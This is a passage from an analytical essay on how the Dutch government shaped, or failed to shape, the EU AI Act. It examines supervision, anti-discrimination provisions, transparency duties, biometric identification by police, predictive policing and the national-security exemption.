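Whether the Netherlands may demand more than Article 27 depends partly on the Act's harmonisation of rules for the internal market, which limits the extra requirements that member states can impose on AI systems. A Dutch law that made the IAMA compulsory for every government algorithm could conflict with that limit.

The Netherlands tried to protect this room for national choices in comments that the Council of the EU circulated on 4 October 2022. It proposed a small change to Article 29, on the duties of users, to make clear that these duties left other obligations under EU or national law intact, and it asked for the same point in the accompanying recital. The Commission's version of Article 29 already contained such a clause, so the Dutch were reinforcing an existing principle. The recital in the final Act contains the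 sentence they wanted, in almost the same words. This success has the clearest documentary support of those the cabinet reported in this area. Adriaansens seems to have had it in mind when she told parliament that the Netherlands had secured clarity about room for national choices on the use of AI.

In her answer to the motion by Leijten and Rajkowski on national supervision, she cited that result and said that each country would appoint its own supervisors, with a European board to coordinate them. The second point was a weaker claim, since the Commission's proposal had included national supervisors from the start. The Dutch had made more specific points in 2021, when they questioned the Commission's role on the board, which it was to chair, and considered three months too short for setting up supervision. In the final Act, a member state's representative chairs the board, and governments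 had a year to designate their supervisors.

Van Baarle had proposed two motions on discrimination, one for concrete anti-discrimination provisions in EU regulations and one for a Dutch bill obliging government and companies to build in safeguards. Adriaansens answered both by saying that the Council's text was firmer about identifying and preventing biases in data. The original proposal had required providers to examine their data for possible biases. The Council's general approach specified biases that could lead to discrimination, and the final Act added a duty to take measures against them. These changes were improvements, but they deal mainly with data. The tax authority's use of nationality was a choice of indicator, so a provider would have to catch it in its risk analysis.

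In 2021 European privacy supervisors proposed banning AI systems that sort people by ethnicity, gender, sexuality or political preference. The Dutch cabinet opposed this because it thought the requirements for high-risk systems were a better way to prevent discrimination. The final Act bans a narrower practice, the use of biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

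Some of the most direct action against discrimination took place outside the Act. After a motion by Lilian Marijnissen, ministries began searching their own systems for indicators related to people's descent, and they did not need EU permission to do so. By October 2021 the social affairs ministry had finished, and Rutte's ministry, General Affairs, had nearly finished.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and general-purpose models

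The cabinet more readily supported transparency in the form of labels, and it welcomed the proposed duties to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. But Kaag's *Fiche* (2021) said it was unclear whether the duty fell on the developer, the platform or both, and that a label would achieve little if people could easily remove it.

The VVD asked whether deepfakes should be on the high-risk list, given the danger to democracy. Ministers preferred labels, on the principle that citizens can judge information for themselves. They were less sure about fake pornographic images, where a label does not undo the harm. They had commissioned Tilburg University to examine whether existing law was adequate, and would decide after that study whether to ask for more in the negotiations.

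The final Act divides the transparency duties between providers and users. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark generated images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose this, but deepfakes did not become a high-risk category.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, became a major issue only in 2023. The general approach already had separate rules for general-purpose systems, and Denmark, supported by Belgium, had wanted providers of these systems to register. In October 2023 Adriaansens and Van Huffelen told parliament that they were paying attention to regulating large systems with many uses, for example through transparency requirements. The PVV feared that Europe would fall behind. The ministers replied that the requirements would also apply to foreign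 providers selling in Europe, and that smaller companies would get guidance and sandboxes.

The Netherlands thus supported some binding rules, but the letter did not specify what providers should disclose. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the underlying models. The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models have further duties. These requirements fit the Dutch preference for transparency, but that preference was too general to show that the Netherlands shaped the details.

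### Registration and supervision in the Netherlands

The Dutch government opened its own public algorithm register in December 2022, the month of the general approach. Entries were voluntary, and in 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found only about 5% of the 433 AI systems it counted at 70 central-government organisations in the register. Two years earlier, the cabinet had presented compulsory registration as a Dutch achievement in Brussels. The missing entries are not evidence that the organisations were breaking the AI Act, because the registration duty did not yet apply and the count included experiments and systems that will never be high-risk.

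The EU has since postponed the start date of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, so public bodies have longer before they must use the European database or carry out the Article 27 assessment. The cabinet had asked for more than three months to organise national supervision, but the Netherlands still missed the final Act's deadline of August 2025. In 2026 the Data Protection Authority urged the new government to speed up implementation (MLex, *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*).

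NL Digital Government explains that the government's 2026 implementation bill divides supervision among existing regulators, each in its own field. This is in line with the position ministers took in October 2023, when they wanted effective supervision that respected the roles of several sectoral authorities. According to the law firm De Clercq, the draft assigns the Data Protection Authority the prohibited practices, the labelling duties and a large part of the high-risk list, including the administration of benefits. Under the bill, a parent who suspects that a benefits algorithm breaks the Act would complain to the Data Protection Authority, which earlier found the tax authority's use of nationality data unlawful.

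## Biometric surveillance, policing and national security

The Netherlands wanted people to have more protection against benefits algorithms than the Commission had proposed, but its main worry about police use of facial recognition was that the Act might ban too much. The cabinet accepted a partial ban on live facial recognition, resisted a complete one, and asked the other governments to keep national security out of the Act.

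### The proposed ban and its exceptions

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing a face or another bodily trait with a database. The police can use it in real time, to check everyone who crosses a station hall against a list of wanted people, or afterwards, to search their files for the face of a robber seen in stored footage. The Commission proposed to ban only real-time use by law enforcement in publicly accessible places. Later identification would be classed as high-risk, so the police could use it if the system met the Act's requirements.

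Article 5 of the proposal made three exceptions to the ban. The police could use the technology to search for specific victims of crime (such as missing children), avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or track down the suspect of a serious crime. The exception for suspects was the widest. It covered 32 categories of offence from the EU's rules on arrest warrants, including fraud and forgery as well as murder, provided the maximum sentence was at least three years.

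A court or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use beforehand, although in urgent cases the police could ask for approval during or after the use. The exceptions applied only in countries that wrote them into national law.

### The cabinet's case against a total ban

Several Dutch parties found the proposal too weak. In questions printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2021), D66 argued that the exceptions largely cancelled the restrictions and asked whether biometric identification in public was desirable at all. GroenLinks feared that the exception for suspects would make such identification frequent. The Socialist Party (SP) asked whether the cabinet would argue for a total ban that also covered the private sector. Volt cited an open letter in which Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch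 and other groups called for a ban on biometric technology that enables mass surveillance.

Ministers answered on 15 October 2021 that they opposed a total ban because it would also prevent lawful use. They considered the exceptions clearly defined and not too broad. They added that leaving a practice out of the ban would not authorise it, since the police would still need a basis in Dutch law. This is legally correct, but it does not address the objection of the parties, which wanted to know whether Dutch law should ever be able to allow live facial recognition in the street. The cabinet evidently thought it should.

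Ministers promised to seek a clearer definition of "real-time". D66 feared that the police could evade the ban by waiting briefly before analysing the images, and GroenLinks gave the example of a ten-second delay. The Commission's definition already included "limited short delays" to prevent this. The final definition is almost the same and still does not specify a number of seconds.

For shops and other private parties, the cabinet relied on data-protection law, which already bars most of them from processing biometric data. It saw no reason to relax those rules and planned to tighten the Dutch exception with a stricter necessity test.

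The European data-protection authorities, including the Dutch one, called for much broader bans in a joint opinion on the Act, which de Volkskrant covered on 21 June 2021. They wanted to ban any automated recognition of faces, voices, gait and other human features in public places. Besides the ban on sorting people by sensitive traits, they wanted a ban on emotion recognition, except for medical and research purposes.

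Three ministers replied in a letter of 18 October, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2021). They shared the authorities' concerns but objected to absolute bans. They argued that, apart from a few prohibitions such as that on torture, the law lets a state interfere with a fundamental right if the interference is necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive means available. An absolute ban would prevent that assessment. They preferred "no, unless" bans, which would let a national legislature make exceptions for weighty reasons. They found the proposed ban on emotion recognition, which did contain exceptions, too loosely defined.

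The argument is weaker than it looks, because a legislature that adopts an absolute ban has also weighed the interests. It has done so once for all cases because it does not trust the authorities to do it well each time. The benefits scandal gave some grounds for this distrust, since officials and judges had failed for years to ask whether reclaiming the full benefit was proportionate. The ministers do not mention the scandal in their letter.

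Data-protection law is less strict about emotion recognition that does not identify anyone and about systems that read behaviour without biometric data, so the cabinet would consult experts on whether to add such systems to the high-risk list or ban particular uses.

### What the Dutch police were already doing

The cabinet considered constant, widespread facial recognition in real time undesirable, in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe. Rejecting this extreme case still leaves room for temporary use, such as at a football match or a demonstration.

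The police had a practical interest in facial recognition. Grapperhaus (2019) explained in *Waarborgen en kaders bij gebruik gezichtsherkenningstechnologie*, a letter he wrote as justice minister, that their reference database contained millions of images, far more than staff could easily compare by eye. When the SP asked what the Act would change for the police, ministers replied that several systems already in use would be classified as high-risk, including those that identify people after the fact.

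They said the ban on real-time use would not affect current practice, because the police leadership had reported giving no permission for such use in public. This was more cautious than the answer given on 28 September by the minister for legal protection, who had said that real-time facial recognition was not happening in the Netherlands. He was responding to questions about police use of software from Clearview AI, a company that collected faces from the internet on a large scale, a practice the final Act bans. The Tweede Kamer later published a correction because the September answer had been too broad. The lack of permission also does not prove that nobody used the technology. D66 pointed out that the police had used facial recognition before without a legal basis, because they had access to it.

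Volt also asked about predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The party expected the European Parliament to seek a stricter ban. Ministers defended the practice but did not say directly whether they would oppose such a ban. They described predictive policing as a continuation of ordinary police work, in which officers go where crime is likely. They said that forecasts did not determine what the police should do, and that officers always checked the results before acting on them.

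This description suits systems that make forecasts about places, such as the Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System, which marked areas where burglary was likely. It is less accurate for systems that assess people. In 2020 Amnesty International criticised a project in Roermond in which the police scored passing cars for the chance that the people inside were pickpockets or shoplifters, objecting that it targeted Eastern Europeans. The cabinet knew of this criticism, since Grapperhaus had answered it in a letter (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie op rapport Amnesty International over massasurveillance*, 2020). The assurance about human checks was not very strong either, because officials had also handled the files that the tax authority's model selected.

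### The coalition agreement and the Council's text

In November 2022, Adriaansens told parliament that the coalition agreement of Rutte's fourth cabinet had guided the Dutch position on police use of biometric identification (*Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, 2022). The cabinet did not want such systems used without strict legal limits and control.

The previous cabinet had already asked for strict conditions and accepted that public bodies need a legal basis for processing biometric data. The new clause in the coalition agreement made those conditions a political commitment, but did not commit the coalition to a ban.

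Adriaansens pointed out that the Council's text banned real-time use by the police and that each country had to regulate the exceptions by law, which gave parliament control. Both features were already in the Commission's proposal. She did not mention that the Council had widened the exceptions. Under its text, a threat no longer had to be imminent, it could concern critical infrastructure, and governments could add other offences that carried a maximum sentence of at least five years.

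The cabinet supported an additional check on providers of biometric identification systems. As Adriaansens explained in May 2022, an outside body would have to assess a system if its provider did not fully apply the harmonised European standards. A provider that applied them fully could still assess its own system.

In its October 2022 comments, which the Council of the EU circulated, the Netherlands asked for looser rules on one biometric technique and stricter rules on two others. It wanted to exclude fingerprint comparison from the definition of remote biometric identification, arguing that the definition was meant for facial recognition and that fingerprint comparison works differently and is 99.9% accurate in practice.

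The comments do not explain that figure. If it meant one false match in every thousand comparisons, a search of a million prints would produce about a thousand wrong candidates. A better argument is that people usually give their fingerprints knowingly and by touch, which is very different from scanning a crowd. The final Act does not exclude fingerprints by name, but it limits the definition to identification without a person's active involvement, typically at a distance. That probably excludes a print taken at a police station, but it is less clear whether it excludes one found at a crime scene.

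The Netherlands asked for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation to be listed as high-risk because of their possible impact on people. Under the proposal, emotion recognition was high-risk mainly in policing and migration. A shop that used cameras to read its customers' moods only had to inform them. The Council did not adopt the request in its general approach, and Adriaansens reported only the duty to inform. The final Annex III lists emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics. The European Parliament had also wanted stricter rules for such systems, so the Dutch were at most partly responsible for the change.

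In February 2023, justice minister Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius sent the Dutch parliament a framework that gives the police ethical and legal guidance on when to use facial recognition (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief over inzetkader Gezichtsherkenningstechnologie Politie*, 2023). The guidance is useful, but it is not the kind of statutory limit the coalition had promised.

### The trilogue and the final Article 5

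The European Parliament entered the trilogue seeking a ban on all real-time biometric identification in public places. It would have allowed later identification only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. It also wanted to ban predictive policing and police use of emotion recognition.

Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, reconstructed the governments' response from more than 100 documents about meetings of their ambassadors. On 29 November 2023 Denmark argued that a ban on emotion recognition should be proportionate and apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position, and all were "generally critical" of extending bans to law enforcement.

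This was close to what the previous cabinet had told parliament in 2021. According to Maggiore and colleagues, eight governments wanted to let the police use live facial recognition for more crimes, but the Netherlands was not one of them. They also do not report that it joined Greece in asking to exempt prisons and border zones. The Dutch government seems to have wanted to protect police powers without pushing for the widest exceptions, although the published account of its position is very short.

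The final Article 5 kept the exceptions but narrowed them. The police may search for a suspect only if the crime is one of 16 listed offences and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it. In urgent cases, they have 24 hours to request authorisation. National law must still permit the use.

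Under the exceptions that the cabinet had called "not too broad", a Dutch law could have allowed the police to use live biometric identification to search for a man wanted for swindling, which carries up to four years in prison in the Netherlands. A Dutch law cannot allow this under the final Act, which permits such searches for suspects in only 16 listed offences, and swindling is not one of them.

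Later identification remained legal, as the cabinet wanted. The police need approval from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours for a targeted search for a suspect. They do not need approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which probably include footage of a robbery.

The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban does not cover policing. The Act also bans systems that infer race or political opinions from biometric data, with an exception for law enforcement. Maggiore and colleagues conclude that the police are free to use such systems. But the exception refers to lawfully acquired data, so the police seem to need at least a legal basis for holding the images.

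The Act still permits most predictive policing. It bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but not forecasts about places or systems that help officers assess a person's involvement in a crime from objective facts. According to Maggiore and colleagues, Spain and the Netherlands are the only EU countries that admit to using predictive policing. They quote Spain's defence of it but no Dutch statement from the trilogue. The outcome suited the Dutch police, but there is no evidence that the Netherlands caused it.

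### From a military exclusion to national security

The Commission's proposal excluded AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. D66 asked whether this was desirable, and the SP regretted that the Act would not cover lethal autonomous weapons. In October 2021 ministers replied that they followed the Commission's reasoning, which was based on the separate treaty rules for foreign and security policy. They opposed fully autonomous weapons but considered them a matter for international law. They did not mention intelligence services or national security in these answers.

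The Netherlands went further in Brussels that same autumn, asking for the Act to exclude national security explicitly because it was an exclusive competence of the member states. The request was among the Dutch comments in a table that the Council of the EU compiled in November. Those comments refer to the ministers' meeting of 14 October, so officials finished them at about the same time as the answers to parliament, or soon after. The third cabinet had already wanted separate treatment for national security in 2020, but the answers that D66 and the SP received did not mention the new request.

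The request relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The governments also wanted an explicit clause because, as Sweden explained in the same table, the treaty article alone might not protect other security measures. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice had held that EU law still applied to telecom companies when national laws made them keep or hand over data for national security. Sweden and Denmark therefore proposed an exemption that applied whether a public body or a private company did the security work.

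The Czech government feared that the Act would cover a system that a security service bought on the market, but not one that the service built itself. Belgium, Spain, Estonia and Latvia also proposed to exempt national security. Malta, by contrast, wanted to allow exemptions only after public consultation and an assessment of the effects on human rights. The Netherlands proposed no wording, so it is unclear whether it wanted the exemption to cover private suppliers.

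The Council's general approach excluded AI used for military, defence or national-security activities, regardless of who carried them out. There is little about this exemption in the Dutch record after 2021. Adriaansens did not discuss it in her sections on the AI Act in May or November 2022. On 18 November 2022 France told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence had to stay "at all costs". Maggiore and colleagues name eight governments that later supported France, and the Netherlands is not one of them. The Dutch vote for the general approach does not show whether the Netherlands supported this exemption, because the ministers voted on the text as a whole. The Netherlands clearly asked for an exemption in 2021, but there is no evidence that it pressed for this version.

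The final Article 2(3) is slightly narrower, excluding systems only where they are used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, but the exemption still applies when private companies do the work. Maggiore and colleagues warn that the police could use AI to watch climate protests without approval or registration if they cited national security. One of the experts they interviewed, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam, considers the exemption contrary to the Court's rulings, which require governments to justify such exceptions and keep them narrow.

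The recitals offer some protection against this. If an intelligence service's facial recognition system is also used for law enforcement or public security, the Act applies to that use. Police who film a demonstration to keep order therefore cannot avoid the Act by using the service's software. But this protection depends on someone finding out what the system is for, and Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* points out that governments often classify such projects, which makes them hard to identify.

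Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would make little difference in practice, because national and constitutional law still protect fundamental rights. Dutch ministers had made much the same argument about facial recognition in 2021. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain or do not expect to be taken seriously.
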